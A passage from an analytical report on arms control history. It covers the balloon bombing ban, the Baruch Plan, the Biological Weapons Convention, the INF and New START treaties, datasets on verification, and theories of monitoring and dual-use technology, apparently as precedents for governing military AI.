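In December 1898 the Russian government proposed that the first Hague Peace Conference should ban dropping explosives from balloons. According to lagen.nu's *Hague Declaration (XIV) on Explosives from Balloons, 1907*, armies had used balloons only on a small scale, but there was much speculation about war in the air. The delegates at first favoured a permanent ban, but Captain William Crozier of the US Army persuaded them to limit it to five years. He argued that nobody could steer a balloon well enough to aim a bomb, but that a better aircraft might one day strike at the decisive point and shorten a war.

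ICRC's *Declaration (IV,1)* also covered "other new methods of a similar nature", so it applied to aeroplanes before anyone had flown one. It bound the parties only in wars among themselves and stopped applying as soon as a state outside the agreement joined the fighting.

The Wright brothers flew in 1903, and the ban expired on 4 September 1905. A second Hague conference renewed it in 1907, to last until the end of a third conference. By then the great powers had noticed the progress in aviation, and France, Germany, Italy, Japan and Russia did not sign. France had ratified the first ban in 1900, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Declaration concerning the prohibition of the discharge of projectiles and explosives*. Seventeen states had joined the renewal when the First World War began, but Britain and the United States were the only great powers among them.

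In November 1911 an Italian pilot dropped small bombs on Ottoman positions in Libya. German airships bombed Belgian and British cities during the First World War. Britain had promised in the 1907 declaration not to bomb from the air, but the promise did not apply in a war against Germany, which had never joined. The declaration was due to last until the third Hague conference, which the war prevented, so it has never expired and still formally bars Britain and the United States from bombing each other from the air.

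The balloon ban's failure counts against one popular theory of why bans work. In a book excerpt reprinted in BlueDot Impact's *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements*, Paul Scharre argues that complete bans do better than complicated rules about use. He cites Thomas Schelling's point that "no gas" is a line everyone can recognise. "No bombs from the air" is just as simple. The ban more likely failed because aircraft became extremely useful, whereas bombs in orbit and on the seabed did not. Like the Outer Space and Seabed treaties, it was adopted early, which made it easy to agree but did not stop governments from abandoning it once the weapon was worth having.

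### The Baruch Plan

The most ambitious proposal for controlling a weapon came in 1946, when the United States was the only country with atomic bombs. A committee led by Dean Acheson of the State Department, with advisers under David Lilienthal, head of a federal power company, proposed an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations. The authority would own and run every uranium mine and refinery, and every plant that made bomb material. It would also license, inspect and supply fuel to national power stations, and do its own research, including on weapons.

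International ownership was meant to make cheating easy to recognise. If each state ran its own enrichment plant, inspectors would have to work out whether the state meant to divert the product, whereas if only the authority could run such plants, finding a national plant would be enough to prove a violation.

President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan to the UN's Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June 1946. Baruch added automatic punishment for violators, which no permanent member of the Security Council could veto. His version would have proceeded in this order:

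1. States agree on a treaty that creates the authority and sets the penalties.
2. The authority surveys the world's uranium, takes over mines and plants, and begins inspections.
3. Once the controls work, the United States stops making bombs, disposes of those it has and hands over its remaining secrets.

Five days later Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet representative, proposed the reverse. States would first ban the making and use of atomic weapons and destroy all existing ones within three months. They would discuss controls afterwards, and the veto would stay.

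Each order would have left one side vulnerable for a time. Under the American plan, the Soviet Union would open its territory and surrender its uranium while the United States still had bombs. If the arrangement broke down halfway, the Americans would have both their arsenal and detailed knowledge of where Soviet industry was. Under the Soviet plan, the United States would destroy its bombs, roughly nine at the time, while nobody could check whether the Soviet Union was building any. This was somewhat less risky for the United States than it looked, since American scientists could have rebuilt the bombs faster than anyone else could build a first one. But Truman told Baruch that the country should not throw away its gun until it was sure that nobody else could arm.

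A better sequence probably wouldn't have saved the plan. In August 1945 Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb. In 1948 Soviet diplomats offered to put the ban and the controls into force at the same time, but for controls they proposed only periodic inspections of plants that states would still own, and the Western majority refused. The American government wasn't acting like a state about to disarm either, as it tested two bombs in the Pacific a few weeks after Baruch's speech.

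The commission endorsed the American approach in December 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. But the Soviet Union could veto it in the Security Council, and the commission gave up in July 1949, a month before the first Soviet atomic bomb test.

An analysis of the episode, included in the BlueDot compilation, finds that radical schemes can win wide support, even from sceptics, but that such support is "tenuous and fleeting". It cites muddled policymaking, secrecy and worries about security as causes. The plan failed even though conditions were very favourable and the misuse and stability rationales for control have rarely been stronger. Two cities had just been destroyed, many people expected atomic bombs in any future major war, and scientists were campaigning for control.

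The idea of using inspections to give early warning of diversion later became part of the International Atomic Energy Agency's safeguards. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty avoided Baruch's problem of sequence by letting the existing nuclear powers keep their bombs.

### The Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans developing, making and stockpiling germs and toxins in types or quantities that have no peaceful justification. Unlike the Chemical Weapons Convention, it has no inspectors. A party that suspects another can ask for consultations or complain to the Security Council. Only Russia has ever filed such a complaint, in 2022, when it accused the United States of running weapons laboratories in Ukraine. The Council rejected Russia's request for an investigation.

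The negotiators had reasons for leaving out verification. Britain, which first proposed the convention, said in 1968 that verification was not technically possible. President Nixon had already renounced the American programme in November 1969, largely because his advisers saw little military use for it, so the United States had less reason to insist on checking its rivals.

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, was one of the three governments that administered it, and then greatly expanded its own weapons programme. From about 1973 it hid much of the work inside Biopreparat, an organisation that claimed to make medicines and vaccines. By most estimates, the whole programme employed around 60,000 people at its peak, across dozens of sites. They worked on diseases including anthrax, plague and smallpox. Ken Alibek, a deputy director of Biopreparat who later moved to the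 United States, said he and his colleagues had believed that the Americans were cheating too. The Americans had stopped, but the convention gave the Soviet government no way to check.

The Soviet biological weapons programme came to light slowly. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists believed them for years. In 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain and described the programme. American and British teams visited four sites in January 1991, and President Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed. Russia has never opened its military biological laboratories to foreign inspectors. This is the worst case of non-compliance in the report because the violation was enormous, lasted almost two decades and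 involved one of the sponsors of the Biological Weapons Convention.

The revelations persuaded governments to try to add verification. Negotiations on a protocol began in 1995, and by 2001 the chairman had a text of about 200 pages that provided for declarations, visits to laboratories and investigations of suspected violations. The United States rejected it in July 2001, arguing that it would expose military and commercial secrets without catching cheats. The argument had some merit, because a fermenter that makes vaccine can also grow anthrax, and a small laboratory can destroy the evidence in hours. American drug companies had also resisted routine inspections, whereas chemical companies had helped to design the inspections for their industry. But several other governments had also worked to weaken the text, and the American rejection spared them from having to defend their objections.

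Nothing has replaced the protocol. The convention had 190 parties by the end of 2025, according to the yearbook summary from SIPRI (2026), the Stockholm peace research institute. A working group on strengthening the convention began drafting text that year, but procedural disputes prevented it from adopting a final report.

Biological weapons also fit awkwardly into an argument about technologies under human control. A pathogen has no goals, so it meets the narrow definition. But some pathogens spread from person to person and mutate, so the attacker cannot control how far the harm goes. Nixon gave this as a reason for renouncing biological weapons, which he said have "massive, unpredictable and potentially uncontrollable consequences". Because he was partly afraid of losing control, the convention is a poor precedent for restricting a technology that does exactly what its owner wants. It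 may be a closer precedent for people who worry about AI escaping control, although its record is not encouraging.

### Two missile treaties that had inspectors

The lack of verification helps explain why the Soviet programme went undetected, but verification did not save the two most thoroughly inspected missile treaties.

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The two sides destroyed 2,692 missiles by 1991 while inspectors watched. The inspections ended in 2001, as the treaty provided. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile, which it later identified as the 9M729. Russia replied that the missile flew less than 500 kilometres, and accused the Americans of installing launchers in Romania that could fire banned missiles. In January 2019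 Russian officers showed a launch tube to foreign diplomats and journalists, who could not determine the missile's range by looking at it. The United States left the treaty that August. American officials also complained that China, which had never joined, had built a large force of such missiles.

New START, in force from 2011, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each, according to the Kyiv Independent's *New START expires, frees US, Russia from decades of nuclear arms restrictions*. Each side could inspect the other's bases up to 18 times a year, and together they carried out more than 300 inspections before the pandemic paused them in March 2020. Russia refused to resume inspections in 2022 and suspended its participation in the treaty in February 2023, during its war in Ukraine. Russia still kept to the warhead limit, according to CENJOWS (2026),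 an Indian military think tank, but the United States could no longer check this properly without inspections.

New START allowed only one extension, which the United States and Russia used in 2021. In September 2025 President Putin offered to observe the treaty's limits informally for another year. President Trump did not take up the offer, and told the *New York Times* in January 2026, "If it expires, it expires." The treaty expired on 5 February. In the podcast episode *(Just Like) New START is Over*, arms control specialists Lewis and Stein (2026) mention a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. Those months passed without a new agreement.

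Russia and the United States blame each other for the end of New START. Gennady Gatilov, Russia's ambassador to the UN in Geneva, told the state news agency that the United States wanted to use its "breakaway nuclear capability" (Sputnik, *New START Not Extended Due to US Push to Maintain Nuclear Capability*, 2026). He presumably meant the American ability to load extra warheads onto existing missiles. Trump called the treaty badly negotiated and said it was "being grossly violated". Secretary of State Marco Rubio argued that real arms control is now impossible without China (Salon, *We’re at risk of an arms race*, 2026). China refuses to join until the other two make large cuts. SIPRI estimates that in January 2026 China had 620 warheads, compared with 5,042 for the United States and 5,420 for Russia, which helps explain why China rejects equal limits and why the United States no longer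 wants limits that leave China out.

Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, says the war in Ukraine and American worries about China's arsenal are key obstacles to extending New START. It doubts that anyone can adapt arms control between two superpowers to three. A government can use inspections to check whether its rival is complying, but inspections can't make it want to keep a limit that no longer suits it. Neither treaty had working inspections when it ended, but in New START's case this was more a result of the quarrel between the United States and Russia than its cause.

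### The Uppsala study of 128 agreements

Individual failures do not show what is typical. The Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University in Sweden has compiled a database of arms control agreements since 1817, and researchers used it to look for patterns at a two-day workshop in April 2026. Wan, Tefera and colleagues, in *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, sorted 128 agreements from 1817 to 2021 into four levels of oversight:

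- Verified compliance: an independent body has access and can confirm what states report.
- Demonstrated compliance: states report on themselves and nobody checks.
- Consultation: states can raise concerns, but no binding procedure follows.
- No oversight.

The bottom level was the most common, accounting for nearly 40 percent of the agreements. The 1990s produced 17 new agreements with verified compliance, the 2000s none and the 2010s two, including New START. Wan and colleagues conclude that verification requires both sides to trust each other while feeling very vulnerable, and that this opportunity has passed.

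The broad pattern is believable, since the end of the Cold War did produce an unusual number of inspected treaties, but the exact numbers deserve less confidence. The study defines its top level as requiring an independent body, yet it counts the INF Treaty and New START as verified, even though American and Russian officers inspected each other under both. Another researcher might also have counted at least one agreement for the 2000s, where the study counts none, because a 2006 treaty that made Central Asia a nuclear-weapon-free zone requires its members to accept International Atomic Energy Agency safeguards. Many of the 17 agreements of the 1990s followed from the same thaw between Washington and Moscow, so they aren't independent pieces of evidence. According to the Alva Myrdal Centre's *Data on Nuclear Rivalries, Negotiations, and Agreements*, the centre's database team has its own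 chapter on verification forthcoming, which may give firmer figures.

The 40 percent figure refers to agreements, but one of the study's headings applies it to "all regulated weapons", which is a different claim because some weapons come under several agreements. A lack of oversight does not mean that an agreement failed. The database begins in 1817, when the United States and Britain agreed to limit warships on the Great Lakes. That agreement provided for no inspectors and is still in force.

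A second paper from the workshop, *Trust but Quantify* (Wan, Miars and colleagues, 2026), scored how demanding verification was in 31 agreements. The score runs from 0 to 100 and combines six features, such as how deep inspectors' access goes and whether inspections happen automatically. Comparing some of the scores with what later happened to the agreements gives a surprising result.

| Agreement | Score | What became of it |
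|---|---|---|
| START I (1991) | 58.69 | Expired in 2009; New START replaced it |
| New START (2010) | 56.84 | Expired in 2026 |
| INF Treaty (1987) | 53.74 | Ended in 2019 |
| Iran nuclear deal (2015) | 48.82 | The United States left in 2018; UN sanctions returned in 2025 |
| Open Skies Treaty (1992) | 36.47 | In force, but the United States and Russia have left |
| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | 18.82 | In force |
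| Antarctic Treaty (1959) | 17.35 | In force |
| Seabed Treaty (1971) | 13.82 | In force |

The four highest-scoring agreements have all ended, and the three lowest in the table survive. Governments demand strict inspections for weapons they value and fear, and they are most likely to want those weapons back. The strictest agreements also tended to have expiry dates. The pattern therefore doesn't show that inspections destroy treaties. An agreement with a low score can still grant strong inspection rights. The Antarctic Treaty lets its main parties inspect any station on the continent at any time.

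Treaties for dangerous weapons scored about 14 points higher on average than those for less dangerous ones, but because of the exceptions, the researchers think politics at the time of negotiation explains the scores better than the danger does. The Soviet Union and the United States could each demand strict terms from the other. Treaties among many states usually had weaker verification, even when the weapons were just as dangerous.

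In *Signed but Not Sealed*, Andersson Sundén, Sánchez García and colleagues (2026) tested whether demanding treaties put states off by measuring the share of signatories that never ratified. They found no significant link between this share and the number of verification mechanisms, though the share was slightly smaller for stricter treaties. They suspect that domestic politics matters more, as when the US Senate rejected the nuclear test ban treaty in 1999. This result also has a selection problem, because the measure leaves out agreements that never opened for signature. One of these was the verification protocol for biological weapons, which put off at least one very important state.

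Governments can get around such obstacles by letting unwilling states stay out. In 2007 a group of governments tired of consensus rules began separate talks on cluster bombs. They agreed on the goal beforehand, set a two-year deadline, allowed voting and brought in campaign groups. Wan, Tefera and colleagues recommend the same method for autonomous weapons. The cluster bomb talks produced a treaty with 111 signatories, but the United States, Russia and China did not sign, and both sides in the Ukraine war have used cluster bombs. According to SIPRI, Lithuania left the treaty in March 2025, the first time any state had withdrawn from a humanitarian arms treaty. Lithuania, Estonia, Latvia, Poland and Finland have since left the ban on anti-personnel mines because they fear Russia.

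A database of concluded agreements can show what terms states accept and how those terms have changed over time, but not how often attempts succeed, because it leaves out proposals like the Baruch Plan that never became agreements. The dataset accompanying Kreps's *The Institutional Design of Arms Control Agreements* is a better starting point for that question, because it lists agreements proposed since 1945, with any dates of signature and entry into force. Even that dataset would miss restrictions that officials considered but dropped before proposing them, so a success rate based on it would probably be too high.

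## What the cases have in common and where they differ

The five surviving treaties differ a good deal in what they require of their members. Under two of them, inspectors visit civilian plants around the world, while one has no verification.

| Treaty | Main rationale | Stage restricted | Military value when signed | Verification | Known breaches | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outer Space Treaty (1967) | Stability, sovereignty | Deployment | Low compared with missiles | National technical means; visits to stations on the Moon | None proven; the Soviet fractional orbital system was a disputed case | In force, more than 110 members |
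| NPT (1968) | Stability | Production, possession, transfer | Very high | IAEA safeguards | Iraq, Libya, North Korea; safeguards breach by Iran | In force, 191 members; North Korea has left |
| Seabed Treaty (1971) | Stability, sovereignty | Deployment | Low | Observation and consultation | None | In force, 94 members by 2014 |
| Chemical Weapons Convention (1993) | Misuse, humanitarian | Every stage from development to use | Low for the great powers, higher for weaker states | Declarations and OPCW inspections | Syria; undeclared stocks in Libya; accusations against Russia | In force, 193 members; original declared stocks destroyed |
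| Blinding laser protocol (1995) | Humanitarian | Transfer, use | Modest and disputed | None | None proven | In force, about 110 members |

The NPT and the Chemical Weapons Convention are the only treaties with proven breaches and the only ones with standing inspectorates. This is probably because governments insist on inspection when a weapon is worth cheating for, and inspectors then find violations that would otherwise stay secret. The 1972 ban on biological weapons has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union broke it on a huge scale for years before anyone could prove it. The absence of proven breaches is therefore weak evidence that states have complied with the Seabed Treaty, since a device on the ocean floor could go unnoticed. It is better evidence for the laser protocol, because an army would notice if many of its soldiers went blind.

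### Whether the rationale or the technology predicts the outcome

The reasons for a treaty are a poor guide to how it turned out. Concern about stability led to the space and seabed treaties, under which members gave up little. It also led to the NPT, which opened nuclear plants in most countries to inspection and which several members broke. Humanitarian concern led to both the Chemical Weapons Convention, which has a large inspectorate, and the laser protocol, which lacks even a complaints procedure. Governments banned biological weapons for much the same reasons as chemical weapons, but only the chemical weapons ban has inspectors.

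Military value fits the table better. Treaties on weapons of little military value had light verification, and nobody has proved a breach of them. When some states valued the weapon highly, negotiators demanded inspectors and some members cheated. But five cases can't establish a rule, and officials defending a ban have a strong motive to call the weapon useless. Value also depends on who owns the weapon. Gas was worth far more to Iraq in 1983, against an enemy with few masks, than to the United States, which had nuclear weapons.

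A treaty's rationale helps explain what it covers and when governments agree to it. Article II of the Outer Space Treaty bans claims to territory, not machines, so nobody could have predicted it from the features of a technology. The Pentagon had known about the military weaknesses of blinding lasers for years, but it cancelled its rifle-mounted laser only after campaigners publicised the injuries such weapons would cause.

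### The monitoring trade-off

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that states seldom agree to limit arms because inspections also reveal information a rival could use in an attack. An inspector who checks a base for banned missiles also learns how to attack the base. They find the usual explanation, fear of secret cheating, incomplete because a state that wants its rival to believe it can let inspectors in. Inspectors who could go anywhere at any time would catch cheating at once, and both sides would save the cost of an arms race.

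Coe and Vaynman express this as a game between two states with a dispute to settle. One of them, the monitor, worries that the other will arm. Each round goes as follows:

1. The monitor either takes costly action, such as an attack or an arms build-up of its own, or offers a settlement. Costly action ends the game.
2. The other state decides whether to open itself to monitoring, and accepts or rejects the offer. Rejection also ends the game in conflict.
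3. If it accepts, it decides whether to invest in new arms. The investment may or may not succeed in that round.
4. If the investment succeeds, everyone knows. If it fails, the monitor may still detect the attempt, and is more likely to do so if the other state is open.

In an arms control deal, the second state promises not to arm and the monitor offers it a better settlement in return. If the monitor catches it cheating, the deal ends. Leaving aside the discount that both states apply to future gains, the deal is safe from secret cheating when

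*[p + d × (1 − p)] × S ≥ p × G − k*

Here *p* is the chance that one round of arming succeeds, and *d* is the chance that the monitor detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded. *S* is what the two states together save by avoiding arms and conflict, so it is the most the monitor can offer as a reward. *G* is what the cheat gains from having the weapon, compared with being caught and punished, and *k* is the cost of trying. The left side is the reward the cheat can expect to lose, and the right side is its temptation to cheat.

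Suppose *p* is 10 percent, *S* is 20, *G* is 60 and *k* is 1. The temptation is 5, and the expected loss is 2 + 18*d*. The deal holds if the chance of detection is at least one in six, or about 17 percent. If the monitor's satellites alone provide that chance, inspectors aren't needed. If the weapon is twice as valuable, so that *G* is 120, the chance of detection must be at least 50 percent. This is one reason negotiators demand stricter verification for more valuable weapons.

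The deal must also be safe for the state being inspected. The more inspectors learn, the better the inspecting state would do in a war or an arms race, and beyond some point it would rather use the information than keep the deal. Suppose that point comes when inspections give a 40 percent chance of detection. Inspections that give a chance between 17 and 40 percent would then support a deal on the less valuable weapon, but no level of inspection would support one on the more valuable weapon.

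In the model, if inspectors could learn only whether a state was arming, and nothing else of military use, some deal would always be possible, however tempting the weapon. The temptation matters because it determines how much inspection a deal needs, and inspection can reveal other militarily useful information.

The severity of the trade-off depends partly on what other secrets a state keeps near the weapon. Coe and Vaynman compare a ban on producing the material for nuclear bombs with a ban on turning it into bombs. The material is produced slowly in a few large plants, while a state could build the bombs quickly in small workshops on any of its military bases. The NPT bans the bomb, but its inspectors mostly track the material, as this comparison would suggest. A secretive government also has more to lose from inspection than one whose press already reports on its armed forces.

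The model has two gaps that matter for the five treaties. It leaves out states that would not arm even without a deal, on the grounds that they don't need one, so it cannot explain why governments sign treaties about weapons they don't want. It also assumes that a monitor that detects cheating can punish it. In Syria, the OPCW's inspectors documented violations for years, but the convention's members imposed no penalty that mattered to Assad.

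### Palaces, battleships and missiles

Coe and Vaynman support the theory with evidence from three periods. After the 1991 Gulf War, the United States wanted proof that Iraq had given up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996, though it planned to restart them once sanctions ended. American intelligence had a poor record of finding Iraqi programmes, and much of the hidden work became known only when Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected.

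Convincing inspections would have had to include Saddam's palaces, which were large enough to hide weapons work, and the security service that concealed the programmes. But Saddam lived in the palaces, and the same service protected him. The United States was trying to have him overthrown, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. Captured recordings show Saddam and his officials discussing whether the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. Senior American officials took Iraq's obstruction as evidence that it still had weapons.

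Coe and Vaynman argue that the United States and Iraq would have avoided the 2003 war if inspection had posed no such danger. This is too confident, because the United States had made Saddam's removal its official policy in 1998 and might not have accepted even a disarmed Iraq under his rule. There is much stronger evidence that he obstructed inspectors partly to stay alive.

Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships but not armies or aircraft. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, and the British Admiralty was sure it would hear about any new one. The Washington and London naval treaties therefore needed no inspectors. Aircraft were harder to limit because a factory that made airliners could soon make bombers. Allied inspectors in Germany after 1919 had shown that supervision could work, but Britain refused to accept it at home. Its stocks of war material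 were dangerously low, and the First Lord of the Admiralty feared that inspectors would expose the "bareness of the cupboard". France might then have stopped believing Britain's promise to defend it.

The best evidence comes from the talks on intermediate-range missiles. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections at any time and place, and later concluded that it could not accept its own proposal. In the second round, which began in 1985, it suggested access to a single missile factory, where a sensor would show whether a missile leaving the plant was a banned type without revealing the technical details of the others. Soviet political leaders decided that their armed forces were resisting inspection mainly to hide waste and incompetence. The weapon was the same in both rounds, but the inspections became less dangerous and the two sides reached a deal.

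The arms races in these cases account for about 40 percent of the world's military spending over two centuries, but that figure doesn't show how much of the spending the trade-off caused. The missile case is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the Soviet leadership changed between the two rounds.

The trade-off also appears in several of the five treaties. American officials accepted weak verification in space partly to protect their spy satellites, and on the seabed partly to protect their surveillance equipment. The NPT and the Chemical Weapons Convention rely on international inspectors. Coe and Vaynman suggest that such a third party could ease the problem, since in principle it can report whether a state is complying and keep everything else secret. This works only if both sides trust the inspectors, and many Iranian lawmakers now say they do not.

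### Distinguishability and integration

Jane Vaynman also studied which technologies make the trade-off severe, in work with Tristan Volpe. Nearly every weapon is related to some civilian technology, so calling a technology dual-use is not very informative. Their paper *Dual Use Deception* (2023) uses two measures instead.

They rate the distinguishability of a technology's military and civilian forms as high or low based on physical features, how states develop and deploy the technology, and how quickly they could convert the civilian form into a weapon. Integration is how widely a technology is used across the armed forces and the civilian economy. They rate it separately for each, based on the range of uses and the cost of each extra unit. Inspectors have to look more closely when distinguishability is low, and a close look reveals more about the rest of the armed forces and the economy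 when integration is high.

Vaynman and Volpe apply these measures to 24 technologies, meant to cover every type of weapon or weapon platform that states have used since the industrial revolution. A few, such as space technology, changed category over time, so there are 29 cases. They leave out components and general tools, such as semiconductors and electricity. Most of these would be widely used and have military uses that are hard to distinguish from civilian ones, and no government has seriously tried to limit them by treaty, so including them would have overstated the support for the theory.

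| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Military form easy to distinguish** | 2 cases, including space technology before 1970. Best prospects for agreement | 16 cases, including warships and lasers. Agreement possible with remote monitoring or limited inspection |
| **Military form hard to distinguish** | 6 cases, including nuclear and chemical technology. Agreement possible with intrusive inspection | 5 cases, including cyber weapons, drones and modern biotechnology. Worst prospects for agreement |

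Five cases are both hard to distinguish and widely used, a category that Vaynman and Volpe call the "dead zone". The main finding is that only one of them, biotechnology, has an arms control treaty, and that treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention, has no verification.

The dataset covers four of the five technologies in this report. Space technology was in the most favourable category when the Outer Space Treaty opened for signature. Satellites had few uses, and American analysts could often identify a Soviet satellite's purpose from its orbit and radio signals. Civilian and military uses of nuclear technology are hard to tell apart because the same plant can make fuel for a power station or a bomb. But nuclear plants are isolated from the rest of the armed forces, so an inspector who visits one learns little about tanks or radar. West German officials worried in 1967 that Soviet inspectors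 would steal commercial nuclear secrets, but did not mention any wider military risk.

Chemical weapons have few military uses, while the civilian chemical industry supplies almost every other industry. Laser weapons are easy to distinguish because they need more robust optics and power supplies than most civilian lasers, and military and civilian lasers both have many uses. Seabed weapons have no category, but a nuclear launcher on the ocean floor would probably belong with the early space weapons because it would have no civilian equivalent and only one use.

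The seabed case also shows a limit of the theory, because an observer has to find a weapon before distinguishing it from anything else. A similar problem affects the high rating for early space technology. The Joint Chiefs warned in 1966 that the United States could not tell whether a particular satellite carried a nuclear weapon. Vaynman and Volpe acknowledge that officials' views were mixed, but the confident officials had large deployments in mind, so the high rating fits a fleet of orbital bombers much better than a single hidden bomb.

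Space technology is the best test of the theory because it moved from the most favourable category to the least favourable after 1970. Spacecraft became able to approach and dock with one another, and a craft that can repair a satellite can also disable it. When the superpowers discussed a ban on anti-satellite weapons in 1978 and 1979, the Soviet Union wanted to include the American Space Shuttle. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that inspections might expose American secrets and disrupt civilian uses of space. The 1978–79 talks failed, and so did another round later in the 1980s.

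The change in category is one possible explanation for these failures, but a theory based only on military value would also have predicted them. By the 1980s, satellites had become essential to conventional forces, so a weapon that could destroy satellites was worth far more than a bomb in orbit had been in 1967.

### What a high compliance rate measures

Abram and Antonia Chayes argued in the early 1990s that states usually mean to keep their treaties. They thought violations came more often from unclear rules or a lack of money than from a plan to cheat, so treaties needed good management more than punishment. George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom replied in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996) that compliance may be high because governments mostly sign agreements that require little of them.

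The depth of cooperation is the change in behaviour that a treaty causes. A state usually gains more by cheating on a deeper treaty while others comply, so a deeper treaty needs a more credible threat of punishment. If states avoid treaties they cannot enforce, the treaties that exist will tend to be shallow and well observed. A high compliance rate would then be no evidence of whether states would keep a more demanding promise.

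The Seabed Treaty fits this argument very closely. As far as anyone knows, no government was planning to put nuclear weapons on the seabed, so every party could comply without changing its plans. A treaty's depth depends on what governments would do without it, and that can change after they sign. The Seabed Treaty's depth could therefore still grow if Russia came to want missiles on the floor of the open ocean.

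The NPT is harder to assess because what it requires in practice varies by member. It required almost nothing of a poor country with no reactors and no enemies, but a great deal of South Korea, whose president was seeking a bomb when the country ratified in 1975. A compliance rate for all 191 members would look excellent, but it would mostly count governments that were never going to build a bomb.

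Looking only at members that wanted nuclear weapons is more informative. Iraq, Libya and North Korea cheated, while South Korea and Taiwan stopped under American pressure. These cases support Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, since members broke the treaty where it required the most of them and kept it where someone could credibly punish them. Keeping their promise to negotiate on disarmament would also require a lot of the five nuclear-weapon states, but nobody can punish them for neglecting it.

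The Chemical Weapons Convention is harder to reconcile with their argument. India and South Korea each destroyed an arsenal while facing an armed rival, and no public evidence suggests that anyone had to threaten them. The United States and Russia missed their destruction deadlines by years, but they kept working and let inspectors watch. The Chayeses described this sort of lapse, and foreign money did more to help Russia finish than a penalty would have done.

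A treaty's depth, meaning how much it changes what states would otherwise do, is also easy to underestimate when states build weapons out of fear of one another, as the superpowers might have done with bombs in orbit. Even if neither side wants the weapon for its own sake, each might build it without a ban.

### Horror, clear rules and domestic politics

Lamberth and Scharre, whose definition of arms control opened this report, ask more broadly whether a restriction is desirable and whether it is feasible. States judge desirability by weighing a weapon's military value against its perceived horror, which includes needless suffering, harm to civilians and the danger of war. Feasibility depends on whether states can agree on a clear rule, control their own forces well enough to keep it and verify each other's compliance. It also depends on how many states must join for the agreement to be worthwhile.

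These factors include some that the formal theories leave out. Coe and Vaynman's inequality omits public revulsion, which was an important part of the campaigns against gas and blinding lasers. The number of states needed helps explain why the seabed talks moved quickly, since only two governments were at all likely to deploy missiles there, whereas dozens might have built a nuclear bomb. The list's weakness is that it doesn't weight the factors. When a weapon is both horrible and useful, as gas was in 1915, the factors point in opposite directions, and a reader who knows the outcome can always say which one mattered more.

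None of these features explains the timing of agreements very well, because a weapon's physical properties usually change slowly. Vaynman's 2026 book examines how domestic political change creates openings for arms control between rivals. Chemical weapons were no easier to inspect in 1987 than in 1984, for example, but Gorbachev had come to power in the Soviet Union and his government accepted intrusive inspection. The change of leadership also helped the missile talks succeed. More recently, Syria opened its hidden chemical sites after rebels overthrew Assad. New leaders can also abandon agreements, as when a US president withdrew in 2018 from the Iran nuclear deal his predecessor had made.

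### Cases on which the theories disagree

Vaynman's two joint papers give different reasons why the superpowers failed to agree on a freeze on long-range missiles in 1964 but limited them in 1972, in the first strategic arms agreement, SALT I. Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites, which let each side count the other's missiles without inspectors. Vaynman and Volpe credit a change in the missiles. In the early 1960s the Soviet Union used the same rockets and launch sites for its space programme and its weapons. By the end of the decade its missiles were in underground silos, while its space rockets had grown larger and still flew from open launch pads.

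The change in the missiles better explains why the Americans stopped asking to inspect space launch sites. American intelligence had already located the main Soviet launch facilities by 1962 but still could not distinguish the missile programme from the space programme. However, the Americans needed photographs to recognise the missile silos, so the treaty probably required both the change in the missiles and the ability to photograph them.

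The theories also differ on why chemical weapons are subject to international inspection and biological weapons are not. Vaynman and Volpe put chemical technology in the group where intrusive inspection is possible and modern biotechnology in the dead zone. This distinction is not entirely convincing, because they describe both kinds of weapon as confined to specialised military units, with related civilian technologies throughout the economy. The amount that inspectors would need to see is a better explanation. A chemical arsenal needs tonnes of agent and thousands of shells, whereas a small laboratory can grow anthrax and destroy the evidence in hours. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, an acceptable level of inspection could catch much of the cheating on chemical weapons but very little on biological ones. Drug companies' resistance to inspection also mattered.

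Vaynman and Volpe count the absence of inspectors for blinding lasers as strong support for their theory. They argue that lasers have so many military uses that inspectors might learn too much, so states would prefer to rely on their own intelligence. That is plausible, but the Vienna negotiations provide little evidence for it, since the states that opposed a production ban mainly objected that there was no time to negotiate verification. Lamberth and Scharre's comparison of horror with military value explains the protocol better, because the injury was shocking and the Pentagon could not identify a military need for the weapon.

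The same comparison explains the NPT poorly. Nuclear weapons were extremely valuable and dozens of states had to give up the option of building them, so a treaty should have been nearly impossible. The isolation of nuclear plants explains why members could tolerate inspectors, but not why they gave up the bomb. The superpower collusion that Coe and Vaynman described in 2015 explains why they did. The two strongest states wanted the treaty, did not have to give up their own weapons, and could pressure hesitant allies.

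### Whether treaties in general achieve their aims

Steven Hoffman and colleagues (2022), in *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*, reviewed research on treaties of every kind. They collected 224 studies and combined the results of the 82 that met a higher standard of quality. Only treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects. Treaties on security, human rights, the environment, humanitarian matters and the sea did not.

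Of the treaty design features the review tested, only enforcement mechanisms appeared to help in treaties outside trade and finance. This fits the argument of Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, but it is discouraging for the five treaties, which have little enforcement of their own. Violations of the NPT and the Chemical Weapons Convention can be referred to the Security Council, where any permanent member can block action.

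An average effect for security treaties is a poor guide to any one of them, however, because it can combine treaties that had large effects with others that had none, and the table above contains both kinds. The available studies are also uneven, because researchers can compare trade before and after an agreement but cannot observe the weapons a government would otherwise have built. Fuhrmann and Lupu's study of the NPT faced this problem.

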